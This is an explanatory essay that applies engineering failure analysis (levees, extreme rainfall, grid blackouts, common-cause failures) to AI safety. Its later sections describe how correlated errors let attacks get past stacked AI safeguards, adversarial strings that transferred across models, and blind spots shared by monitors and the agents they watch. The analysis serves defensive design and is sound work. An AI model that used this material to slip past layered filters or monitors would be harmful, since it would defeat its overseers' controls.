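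Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in shape between two sources takes at least 1,570 exceedances from each. A tide gauge that records two peaks a year would take 785 years to collect that many, while an AI developer can generate more in an afternoon. But more data did not stop the toxicity scores, which could not go above 1, from piling up near that limit and distorting the fit. When Zhou converted them to a scale without a limit, the apparently heavy tails became light.

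### New Orleans and Hurricane Katrina

After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Congress authorised the US Army Corps of Engineers to build a new system of levees and floodwalls. The Corps designed it for the Standard Project Hurricane, a hypothetical storm that the US Weather Bureau had put together in 1959 from records of real ones. It was meant to be the most severe storm reasonably typical of the region. The Bureau used statistics to set features such as the central pressure, but relied on judgement to decide which combinations were too rare to include. Government meteorologists published a more severe version in 1979, but the Corps kept the original for most of the work.

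Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. The Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force, which the Corps set up to investigate, counted 50 major breaches. In 46 of them, water poured over a levee or wall and washed away soil until the structure gave way. Most of these were in the east of the city and in neighbouring St Bernard Parish, along the shipping channels, where surge and waves in many places exceeded what the Corps had designed for.

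The other four breaches happened while the water was still below the top of the wall. One was on the 17th Street Canal and two were on the London Avenue Canal, both of which drain the city into Lake Pontchartrain. The fourth was on the Industrial Canal. At 17th Street, the rising water pushed the wall outwards and opened a gap between the wall and the soil on the canal side. Water filled the gap and pressed on the lower part of the wall, and the soil behind the wall slid away on a layer of soft clay. The designers had not considered that this gap might form. On the London Avenue Canal, water pressure built up in the sand under the levee.

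The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, reviewed the investigation. In 2006 they asked the task force to distinguish more clearly between places where the surge exceeded the authorised level of protection and places where the wall broke even though the surge stayed within that level. In the notation of $w$ and $W$, the storm went outside $W$ in much of the east, so the guarantee no longer applied there. At 17th Street the wall failed while the water was still inside $W$, so the guarantee was false.

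The remedies are different too. If the Corps had assumed a stronger hurricane, it would have built higher levees in the east, and these might have kept the water out. At 17th Street, the same assumption could have led it to build a taller wall without addressing the soft clay underneath.

Some walls do not fit neatly into either group. The ground under New Orleans is sinking, and builders had measured some heights from an outdated reference level. Parts of the walls on the Industrial Canal stood more than half a metre lower than intended, so water could overtop them without reaching the design level. An investigator therefore has to compare the surge with the wall's actual height that day as well as its designed height.

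The National Academies warned that the task force's 2008 draft report did not settle every question, and the task force worked for the Corps, which had built the levees. But engineering teams outside the Corps also concluded that the drainage canal walls failed at water levels lower than they were designed to withstand.

Investigators of AI failures need to make the same distinction. If a driverless car hits someone in weather its designers allowed for, the car or the safety argument has a fault, and changing the weather limits will not correct it.

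### Probable maximum precipitation

The United States has more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people, and about 50 nuclear power plants. For over 75 years, engineers have designed such structures for floods from the "probable maximum precipitation", the greatest depth of rain that is physically possible over a given area in a given time. As the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) explains, analysts estimate it from a catalogue of extreme storms:

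1. They decide which recorded storms could have happened over the site, and move them there on paper.
2. They scale up the rain to match the moistest air that could occur. If a storm had 40 millimetres of water in the air above it and the maximum is 50, they multiply its rainfall by 1.25.
3. In mountains, they adjust for the effect of the terrain, using the ratio between the 100-year rainfall at the site and at the storm's original location.

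The largest result becomes the bound, so much depends on a few storms and on judgement about them. In July 1942, 780 millimetres of rain fell in four and a half hours near Smethport, Pennsylvania. The region had no conventional rain gauges, so investigators collected more than 400 readings from buckets and other containers, and the record figure came from a mason jar. Nobody knows how many comparable storms went unmeasured. Estimates for much of the eastern United States depend strongly on how far analysts think the Smethport storm could have moved.

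The National Academies also find little scientific support for the assumption that rainfall increases in proportion to moisture, though they accept the scaling as a plausible safety factor. More basically, they object that nobody has made a compelling case that rainfall has an upper limit, and real storms have exceeded some of the estimates. The traditional definition assumes such a limit, which in extreme value theory means a negative shape parameter, and the data do not establish that the parameter is negative.

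Nevertheless, the National Academies call the method a successful engineering standard, because floods larger than the design flood have very rarely destroyed structures built to withstand it. A doubtful theory can still produce a bound with plenty of margin, but nobody can tell how large that margin is or whether a warmer climate is reducing it.

The National Academies propose to redefine probable maximum precipitation as the depth of rain that has an extremely low yearly probability of being exceeded in a specified climate period. Regulators would then have to state the probability they accept. Rough assessments put the yearly probability of exceeding current estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. If that probability were 1 in 10,000 at each of the 16,000 high-hazard dams, the National Academies expect that about two dams a year would be subject to catastrophic failure, which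 the public would probably not accept. The same calculation was just as relevant under the old definition, but nobody had a reason to do it when the bound was described as a physical maximum.

Rainfall records cover decades or perhaps a century, which is too short to estimate probabilities this small. The long-term plan is to run climate models detailed enough to simulate individual storms, repeat the runs many times with slightly different starting conditions, and count how often extreme rain occurs. The results would depend heavily on how the models represent processes such as the formation of raindrops. Short, local storms are the hardest to simulate accurately, and they matter a great deal because half of the high-hazard dams have catchments smaller than 20 square kilometres. The National Academies therefore want a project to test the models before anyone relies on them. In the meantime,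 they would improve the storm catalogue and adjust existing estimates for rising temperatures.

The US Code section *Improving probable maximum precipitation estimates* already directs the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to consult on a plan for new estimates within six years of the report, or by 2030. Further updates would follow at least every ten years, and each must account for changing conditions.

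Recent storms show why the work is urgent, though they need to be interpreted carefully. In 2015, more than 50 dams burst in South Carolina after over 41 centimetres of rain fell in six hours, according to Engineering's *Expert Panel Recommends Major Update for Key Rainfall Metric*. Many were small dams designed to much lower standards, so their failure does not show that the rain exceeded the probable maximum. In September 2024, three months after the National Academies published their proposal, Hurricane Helene and the rain just before it dropped about 78 centimetres on one weather station in the mountains of North Carolina. Three-day totals in many places were above NOAA's 1,000-year estimates. One such storm does not prove those estimates wrong. If a country has 1,000 places with independent weather, at least one of them will have a 1,000-year storm in about 63% of years. It would be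 much stronger evidence if rainfall often exceeded the estimates at the same few sites.

### What failure-free tests show about AI systems

The rule about clean years also applies to hours, miles or queries. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000 hours. This holds only if the test conditions match those of actual use and the system stays the same.

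Driverless cars are the best-known example. US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving in 2013. The RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The required distance grows quickly as the target gets stricter. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates 844 million miles for a rate about half the human one, with a safety factor of two.

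Testers usually know something about a car before it reaches the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this knowledge can reduce the testing needed. The tester states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. With 90% confidence beforehand, 69 million miles without a death are enough, while with 10% confidence it takes 476 million. The required mileage therefore differs about sevenfold depending on the earlier evidence, which rests on its own assumptions.

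A large fleet can cover such distances, but developers keep updating the software along the way. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that any change to the code invalidates the statistics. This seems too strict for a small correction, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple, unchanging safety system could keep the overall rate roughly constant. Still, anyone who adds up miles from different versions assumes that no update made the car worse.

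What happens after a failed attempt also matters for AI agents. To test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, developers sometimes divide the task into steps and start the agent at the beginning of each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four steps and ten failed attempts at each. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in actual use before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

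These 40 failures justify very different limits on the number of attempts, depending on whether the agent can save its work. In the worst case consistent with the record, the agent succeeds at each step about 9% of the time. If every failure sends it back to the start, it must succeed at all four steps in a row, which has a chance of about 6 in 100,000, and the record supports up to 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. The chance of getting them within ten attempts is about 0.8%, and the record supports no more than ten.

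Both limits assume that in actual use, whatever the history of earlier attempts, the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step than it was in the test. The researchers call this the transport assumption. An agent that learns from its mistakes, or gets a hint from a user, could violate it. The assumption belongs on the list of environment bounds because the test does not check it.

Extreme value theory can extend tests of language models to larger numbers of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated for each query the probability $q$ that the model's answer would show an unwanted behaviour, even if no answer had shown it, and then examined how the largest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries. In their model, $-\ln q$ for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If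 it is 10 for 100 queries and 8 for 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 is 5.12, so the worst query's probability rises from about 1 in 22,000 at 100 queries to about 1 in 170 at 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for planning, but a factor of ten is a wide error for a safety limit. They also drew both sets of queries from the same source. The forecast would become unreliable if an attacker adapted to the model or users found a new purpose for it, just as flood forecasts become unreliable when the climate changes.

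Testers can also deliberately make rare failures more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

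### Choosing an attacker

A return period cannot describe an attacker, who looks for the weakest point and chooses when to strike. Nuclear regulators instead use a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a plant's security must be able to defeat, including their training, weapons, vehicles and any help from an employee. The US version excludes deliberate attacks by aircraft. In 2007, the regulator decided that other government agencies should prevent those attacks and that plants should prepare to limit the damage. A bound on attackers can therefore also determine who is responsible for attacks beyond it.

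RAND (2024) did something similar for the weights of advanced AI models, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a model without any restrictions. It defined five categories of attacker and a security level for each:

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
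| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, eight independent layers |

RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. Experts scored how feasible each one was for each category of attacker. The researchers then generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers had a realistic chance of using the method it blocks. This is a worst credible case based on judgement. Like the rainfall estimates, it relies on an incomplete record of past events, and the gaps are largest for the most capable attackers,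 whose operations often stay hidden for years. RAND therefore warns that its scores may underestimate the threat.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some considered the SL3 measures sufficient against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. As with floods, the estimates are weakest for the rarest and most damaging events. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026, sets out requirements for that level, but its publication does not show that any data centre meets them.

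RAND's definitions also use the words "likely" and "most", so a system can meet them and still face a risk of breach that grows with repeated attempts. If a system defeats 95% of the operations it is designed for, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 64%. The chance would be higher if attackers learned from each failure.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report that applies the same approach to the ideas behind the models, calls its framework conditional rather than prescriptive. The framework describes the security probably needed against a given attacker and leaves others to choose the attacker. A company that announces it has reached SL3 has therefore said which attackers it planned for, without showing that more capable ones are unlikely to come.

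### How wide to make the bound

A wider bound reduces exceedances but costs money or usefulness. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out how to balance the two for a dike. Suppose each extra metre costs $c$, a flood causes a loss $L$, and the yearly chance of a flood falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every $b$ metres of height. If $r$ is the interest rate used to value future losses, the total cost is lowest when the yearly chance of a flood is

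$$p = \frac{c\,b\,r}{L}.$$

The best annual flood probability is about 1 in 22,000 if the cost is 50 million euros per metre, $b$ is 0.3 metres, the interest rate is 3% and the loss is 10 billion euros. Making floods ten times rarer would require another 0.7 metres, at a cost of 35 million euros.

The effort needed for extra safety depends heavily on the shape of the tail. At the tide gauge described earlier, raising a wall from the 100-year to the 10,000-year level takes 0.3 metres if the shape parameter is −0.2 and more than 5 metres if it is 0.2. Someone who cannot tell which case applies does not know how much effort a wider bound will take, or whether it is worth it.

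For AI systems, a major drawback of assuming a larger disturbance is that the system becomes less useful. A driverless car that always allows for ice will drive slowly on dry roads. SL5 would put model weights on an isolated network and prioritize security over keeping the service running. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, because doing so would slow research. Restricted interfaces can help by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it.

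However, Van Dantzig's formula is a poor guide to security because it treats the chance of a flood as independent of what people do elsewhere. If a company hardens its network, an attacker may bribe an employee instead, and RAND warns that strong defenses against one type of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. Very strict rules may even create weaknesses, because a researcher who finds the approved process too slow may keep an extra copy of the weights somewhere convenient. Less secure copies are among the 38 attack routes RAND lists.

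How wide the bound should be also depends on what happens when it is exceeded. A driverless taxi can often pull over when the rain becomes too heavy, so its designers can accept a limit that the weather exceeds several times a year, as long as the car detects the problem in time. A narrow bound is much harder to justify for a levee, which has to hold back water throughout the storm, or for model weights, which a company cannot recall once someone has copied them.

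## Checking for combined failures: electricity blackouts

A flood level bounds one disturbance at a time. Power grids are so large that some part is nearly always out of order, so grid engineers also have to decide how many simultaneous failures to plan for. Most use the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N elements (lines, transformers, generators and so on) to keep running within its limits after the sudden loss of any one of them.

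### How the N-1 rule works

Here $W$ contains N disturbances, each the loss of one element, and $S$ is the requirement that voltages, frequency and the flow on every line stay within their limits. The grid's operator takes a computer model of the grid in its current state, removes one element, and calculates whether the rest stays within the limits. It then restores that element and removes the next. Control rooms typically repeat such checks every 5 or 10 minutes, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). If one of the losses would breach a limit, the operator changes something in advance, for example by ordering another power station to start.

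Checking combined failures takes far more work than checking single ones. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single failures, but 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. Operators therefore check only selected pairs, such as two lines on the same towers.

For the other pairs, operators rely on the two elements rarely failing close together. Suppose two elements each fail once a year, and the operator needs half an hour after a failure to make the grid N-1 secure again. If the failures are independent, both elements will fail within half an hour of each other about once in 9,000 years. If a storm can knock out both, they will fail together far more often than that.

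The rule limits the kind of failure as well as the number. It covers only cases where the lost element disconnects and everything else behaves as modelled. A generator that stays connected but provides less voltage control than modelled is outside $W$, even though nothing has visibly broken.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost power. Restoring supply took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The grid operators' calculations had shown the system to be N-1 secure throughout that morning, according to Digital Substation's summary of the official investigation.

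ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by engineers from two operators that the blackout had not affected. In *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel calls the blackout the first in Europe where the problem was excessively high voltage.

Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, a flow of energy that moves back and forth between the power source and the electric and magnetic fields of lines and machines. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A power line does both. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that the amount a line supplies stays roughly constant, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. A lightly loaded line therefore raises the voltage.

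Conventional power stations can adjust how much reactive power they absorb as the voltage changes. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb it in fixed proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage. When a solar plant reduced its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose.

Wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity that morning, much of it in the south-west. Ten conventional plants were available to control voltage dynamically, fewer than usual, and few of them were in the south. In the half hour before the collapse, power flows and voltages swung back and forth, first from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. The second oscillation was of a familiar kind, in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other.

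The Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure by connecting more lines and reducing the flow from Spain to France, and the oscillations died away. These measures also reduced the load on the Spanish lines, which raised the voltage. During the oscillations the voltage had repeatedly dipped, so Spanish operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. They had to reconnect these by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use. They had also ordered a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to start, but it needed an hour and a half to do so.

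The rest took less than 90 seconds. The voltages in this table come from the panel's earlier factual report, ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), and the Spanish grid operator's account, Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025).

| Time | Event | Voltage on the 400 kV network |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants start to reduce output, by about 500 MW in all | Below 420 kV and rising |
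| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW | 418 kV at the site before the trip, 424 kV after it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW | 430 to 434 kV in the last readings there |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, 928 MW | Still rising |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins | Still rising |
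| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | Still rising |
| 12:33:23 to 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops and the system collapses | Above 480 kV at one substation |

Generators protect their equipment by disconnecting when the voltage is too high. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power until the transformer tripped. The trip also reduced the load on the lines carrying their output. Both effects raised the voltage for other generators, and when those disconnected, the voltage rose further. Many rooftop solar systems switched off for the same reason, and the operator could not see them.

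The usual European limit for 400-kilovolt lines is 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed 435. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so the grid could be within its limit and almost at the voltage where they were allowed to disconnect. Some disconnected even earlier because their owners had set the protection to act at too low a voltage or without a time delay. At Granada, the voltage was too high on the generators' side of the transformer, while the 400-kilovolt side was well within its limit. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer was still adjusted for the low voltages of a few minutes before.

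### What load shedding did

Spain and Portugal had an automatic defence against a collapse. When generation falls short of demand, a grid's frequency drops below its normal value (50 hertz in Europe). Relays then disconnect some customers until demand matches generation again.

The relays worked as designed. According to Red Eléctrica, they disconnected about 2,600 megawatts of pumps at pumped-storage plants, then industrial customers using about 1,400 megawatts. They also disconnected other customers on local networks. But these loads had also been absorbing reactive power and keeping current on the lines. Disconnecting them raised the voltage, and more generators tripped. The operator adds that load shedding spread the voltage problem to the northern half of the country.

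Load shedding probably did not decide the outcome, because it began only after Spain had lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds, when the peninsula was already falling out of step with the rest of Europe. The panel concludes that the defence plans could not have stopped a cascade driven by high voltage. The plans were designed for a shortage of power, which disconnecting customers helps to relieve. In this blackout, high voltage caused the shortage, and disconnecting customers raised the voltage further.

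The measures against the oscillations had a similar side effect half an hour earlier. A designer who checks each remedy only against its own problem will miss such interactions. One way to look for them is to make a table with a row for each remedy and a column for each environment bound, and record in each cell whether the remedy moves the system towards or away from that bound.

### Was the grid really N-1 secure?

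Red Eléctrica describes the event as far beyond the N-1 criterion. Its report lists 18 circumstances and numbers the failures among them up to N-12. The first two circumstances are the oscillations, the third is that conventional power stations did not absorb the reactive power they should have, and most of the later ones are generators disconnecting.

This count treats each step of the cascade as a separate failure. N-1 is partly meant to prevent cascades, so the test normally includes any losses that the first one causes. The Granada trip removed 355 megawatts, about a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor, and an N-1 secure grid should survive that. The case is complicated by the voltage already climbing and smaller plants having dropped out in the previous minute, but the grid was probably not N-1 secure by 12:32:57, even if calculations had shown that it was.

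The calculations depended on how generators would behave, and Red Eléctrica (2025) explains in a statement on its report that it planned that day, as on any other, on the assumption that every plant would meet its obligations. A simulation based on this assumption can show that the grid survives the loss of any one component when the real grid would not. Simulating more losses, including every pair, would not have corrected this, because every simulation would have included the same wrong assumption.

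### Causes, recommendations and responsibility

The panel does not name a single cause. Its simulations show that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia (the tendency of heavy spinning machines to resist changes in frequency) would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. This counts against the popular explanation that the grid had too few heavy generators turning, though those machines could have helped by controlling voltage. According to Bialek, Portugal required its wind and solar plants to help control voltage and had no voltage problem of its own until Spain's collapse brought it down.

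As Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises them, the panel's recommendations include these:

- Generators should respond to the voltage wherever possible instead of absorbing reactive power in a fixed proportion.
- Shunt reactors should switch automatically.
- Spain should keep to the European limit of 420 kilovolts, which would restore a margin below the point where generators disconnect.
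- Operators should check generators' protection settings and investigate every unexpected trip, even on ordinary days.
- Defence plans should detect and react to fast changes in voltage, and load shedding should avoid disconnecting solar plants along with the customers around them.

The recommendations are voluntary, and some of the evidence behind them is incomplete. The panel could not find out why certain generators tripped, because their owners had no fault recordings. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) also quotes the panel's warning that the exact order of events is uncertain where clocks were not synchronised.

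The panel's job did not include assigning blame, and since June 2025 the parties have disagreed about who was at fault. At a news briefing that month, Red Eléctrica's head of operations said that there would have been no blackout if conventional power stations had done their job of controlling the voltage (Power Technology). The generating companies' association, aelēc, commissioned a study that blames the operator for having too little capacity to absorb reactive power and for managing the grid badly (Strategic Energy, 2025). In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), aelēc's president adds that on the day of the blackout the operator ran the grid with the year's lowest level of conventional generation, despite earlier warnings about voltage. The Spanish government's investigation faulted both sides.

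Each side has solid evidence. The panel found that several large conventional generators reached their required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. But a plant in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica decided in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI, a research institute whose review Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, notes that the number of voltage-controlling plants scheduled for that day was the lowest of 2025. The plan made no allowance for underperformance, although with so few plants it could tolerate little.

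This assumption was poor because the rules gave the companies that had to keep it true little reason to do so. The rules did not specify how quickly a conventional plant had to respond to a change in voltage, and a plant that delivered too little paid no penalty.

Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and power plant owners in April 2026, citing signs of breaches, some of them long-lasting, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). In December it proposed its first fines, for minor breaches that carry a maximum fine of 600,000 euros, as Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports. The cases it classed as very serious, including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company and Iberdrola, are still open. About fifty cases should close by March 2027, with Red Eléctrica's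 left until last.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

In Britain's blackout the shortage of power was real, and load shedding stopped it. At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Such strikes are common, and the line was back in service within seconds. But the disturbance also led to the loss of several generators, as the grid operator National Grid ESO (2019) set out in its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019*:

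| Loss | Size | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators on local networks | about 150 MW | Protection reacted to the electrical jolt from the lightning |
| Hornsea One offshore wind farm | 737 MW | Its control system became unstable when the voltage dipped |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford gas plant | 244 MW | Its speed sensors disagreed |
| More small generators | about 350 MW | Protection reacted to the fast fall in frequency |

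The operator held enough fast reserve to replace 1,000 megawatts, the largest single loss it expected. Every loss in the table is smaller than that, but together they come to nearly 1,500 megawatts. The frequency fell to 49.1 hertz. It had begun to recover when a gas turbine at Little Barford stopped, removing another 210 megawatts. The frequency then fell to 48.8 hertz, and relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers. The frequency was back to normal within five minutes, and all the customers had power again within about 45 minutes.

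If the wind farm and the gas plant had failed independently, losing both within a second would have been extraordinarily unlikely. But the lightning affected both at once and exposed a hidden weakness in each. The small generators' failures were linked for a simpler reason, which is that many used the same type of protection with similar settings. An operator who counts them as thousands of separate machines will greatly underestimate how many can disconnect together.

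### Texas, February 2021

In Texas the shared cause lasted for days. A severe cold spell reached the state in February 2021, raising the demand for heating while it froze power plants and gas wells. The grid operator, ERCOT, had considered extreme cases when it prepared for the winter, but none was this bad:

| | ERCOT's extreme case for the winter | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest demand | about 67,000 MW | about 77,000 MW, if nobody had lost power |
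| Generation out of service | about 14,000 MW | about 34,000 MW on average for more than two days, about 52,000 MW at the peak |

The two outage figures are not strictly comparable, because the peak figure counts wind and solar plants at full capacity, which ERCOT never expected them all to reach in winter. Even using the two-day average, ERCOT underestimated outages by about twice as much as it underestimated demand.

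Assuming that power plants fail independently would greatly understate the risk here. Suppose a grid has 100 equal plants, and each is out of service 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that 34 or more are out at a given moment is less than one in a billion. During the cold spell, about a third of ERCOT's capacity was unavailable for two days.

*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States*, the official inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the reliability organisation NERC (2021), traced 44% of the region's generating failures to freezing and 31% to fuel problems, mostly a lack of gas. Gas and electricity supplies depended on each other. ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts to prevent a total collapse. Some of these cuts took power from gas wells and processing plants that nobody had registered as critical,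 which left less gas for the power stations.

The inquiry also found that 81% of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures above the minimum operating temperature stated by the plant's owner. These plants failed inside their stated bounds, as happened at the 17th Street Canal in New Orleans. Using a lower temperature in ERCOT's planning case would not have corrected this. ERCOT also needed evidence that the plants could operate at their stated limits.

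### The beta-factor model

Engineers need a way to put shared causes into a calculation, even a crude one. Karl Fleming proposed the simplest in 1975 for nuclear plants. Suppose two protections each fail with probability $Q$ when needed, and a fraction $\beta$ of each one's failures comes from a cause that disables both. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2.$$

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers coincidences. If each protection fails 1% of the time and a tenth of failures are shared, the first term is 0.1% and the second 0.008%. Together they make about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent protections. The shared term also determines which improvements are worthwhile:

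| Arrangement | Chance that every protection fails |
|---|---|
| Two protections, fully independent | 0.01% |
| Two protections, a tenth of failures shared | 0.11% |
| The same with a third protection that shares the same cause | 0.10% |
| Two protections, each failing half as often, a tenth shared | 0.05% |
| Two protections, a hundredth of failures shared | 0.02% |

Adding a third protection of the same kind achieves almost nothing. Reducing the fraction of failures that the protections share helps most, and engineers try to do this by using different designs, suppliers, locations and maintenance crews.

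Finding $\beta$ is the hard part. Records of past failures are the best source, but shared failures are rare, so engineers often score a design against a checklist of what its parts have in common. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, uses such a checklist and gives values of roughly 1% to 10% for sensors.

A single average can also understate the risk of combined failures during extreme events. In a typical year, most outages at two Texan gas plants are unrelated, so $\beta$ for the year is small. But during a severe freeze, when customers need power most, most of the plants' outages share a cause. A better calculation treats the freeze as a separate case, with its own probability and failure rates.

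### AI safeguards built from similar models

Developers of AI systems often combine several safeguards. They may train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, use a second model to screen what users type, and use a third to check the answers. It would be a mistake to estimate the chance that all three fail by multiplying their failure rates, because the models may come from the same company, or even start as copies of the same model, and developers train most language models on much the same internet text.

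*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options to a question, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors. However, larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed, so buying the second model from another company may help less than a developer hopes.

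The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value of $\beta$. It applies directly to a common safeguard in which a second model answers the same question and the system raises an alarm if the answers differ. When both models are wrong, this check would catch only 40% of the errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Mistakes also became more similar as models became more capable. If that trend has continued, $\beta$ may be rising while $Q$ falls, and the improvement in each safeguard would then overstate the improvement in the whole system.

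Attackers can exploit these similarities. In 2023, Zou and colleagues created strings of text that made small open models answer harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models. The strings worked far more often on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. The researchers suggested this was because one of the open models had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Those models are long out of date, but the example shows how training data can create a shared weakness between products from different organisations.

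A developer can estimate the overlap by running every safeguard on the same test attacks, including those that another safeguard has already stopped. Suppose two safeguards each miss 100 of 10,000 attacks. If their failures are independent, the second should miss about one of the 100 that the first missed. If it misses about 11, roughly a tenth of the failures are shared. This estimate holds only for attacks like those in the test. Someone looking for an input that defeats both safeguards will find one more often than random attempts would.

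The N-1 rule suggests also testing the system with each safeguard switched off in turn, to see whether the rest still stop the attacks. The Spanish blackout suggests checking how each safeguard's response affects the others. For example, a filter that blocks a request and invites the user to rephrase it also lets an attacker test the filter without penalty.

Monitors need particular care because they often depend on the system they watch. If a driverless car's planner and its safety monitor both use the same camera, and glare hides a pedestrian, the planner will drive on and the monitor will not raise an alarm. Something similar can happen inside a single neural network. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the results of an agent's actions, warns that when one system both predicts the future and scores the agent's behaviour, shared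 representations and data create common-mode failure. If the internal representation has lost an obstacle, both the plan and its safety score will be wrong. The survey adds that evaluating an agent with such a model is only informative if the model is sufficiently independent of that agent. It bases these warnings on how the systems are structured and gives no failure rate.

However, a completely separate monitor would miss a plan that never appears in the model's output, while a monitor that reads the model's internal activity may detect it. A developer can keep the internal monitor and add a protection that does not depend on either model's judgement, such as withholding the passwords the agent would need to do serious damage. That protection can also fail if someone stores a password where the agent can read it, but a prompt that causes both models to err does not make this more likely.

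## Finding out what happens just past the bound

Two systems with the same guarantee can behave differently once their environment leaves the bounds. One may perform worse for a while and recover, while the other fails completely. Engineers have to learn how a system will behave there from accidents, tests and analysis separate from the guarantee. The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 allow an unusually good comparison, because they struck four nuclear plants along about 230 kilometres of Japanese coast.

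### Four plants and one tsunami

Every reactor that was running shut down automatically when the ground shook. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so pumps must keep carrying that heat to the sea. The pumps need electricity, which normally comes from outside power lines. If those fail, diesel generators take over, and batteries keep the instruments and some of the controls working.

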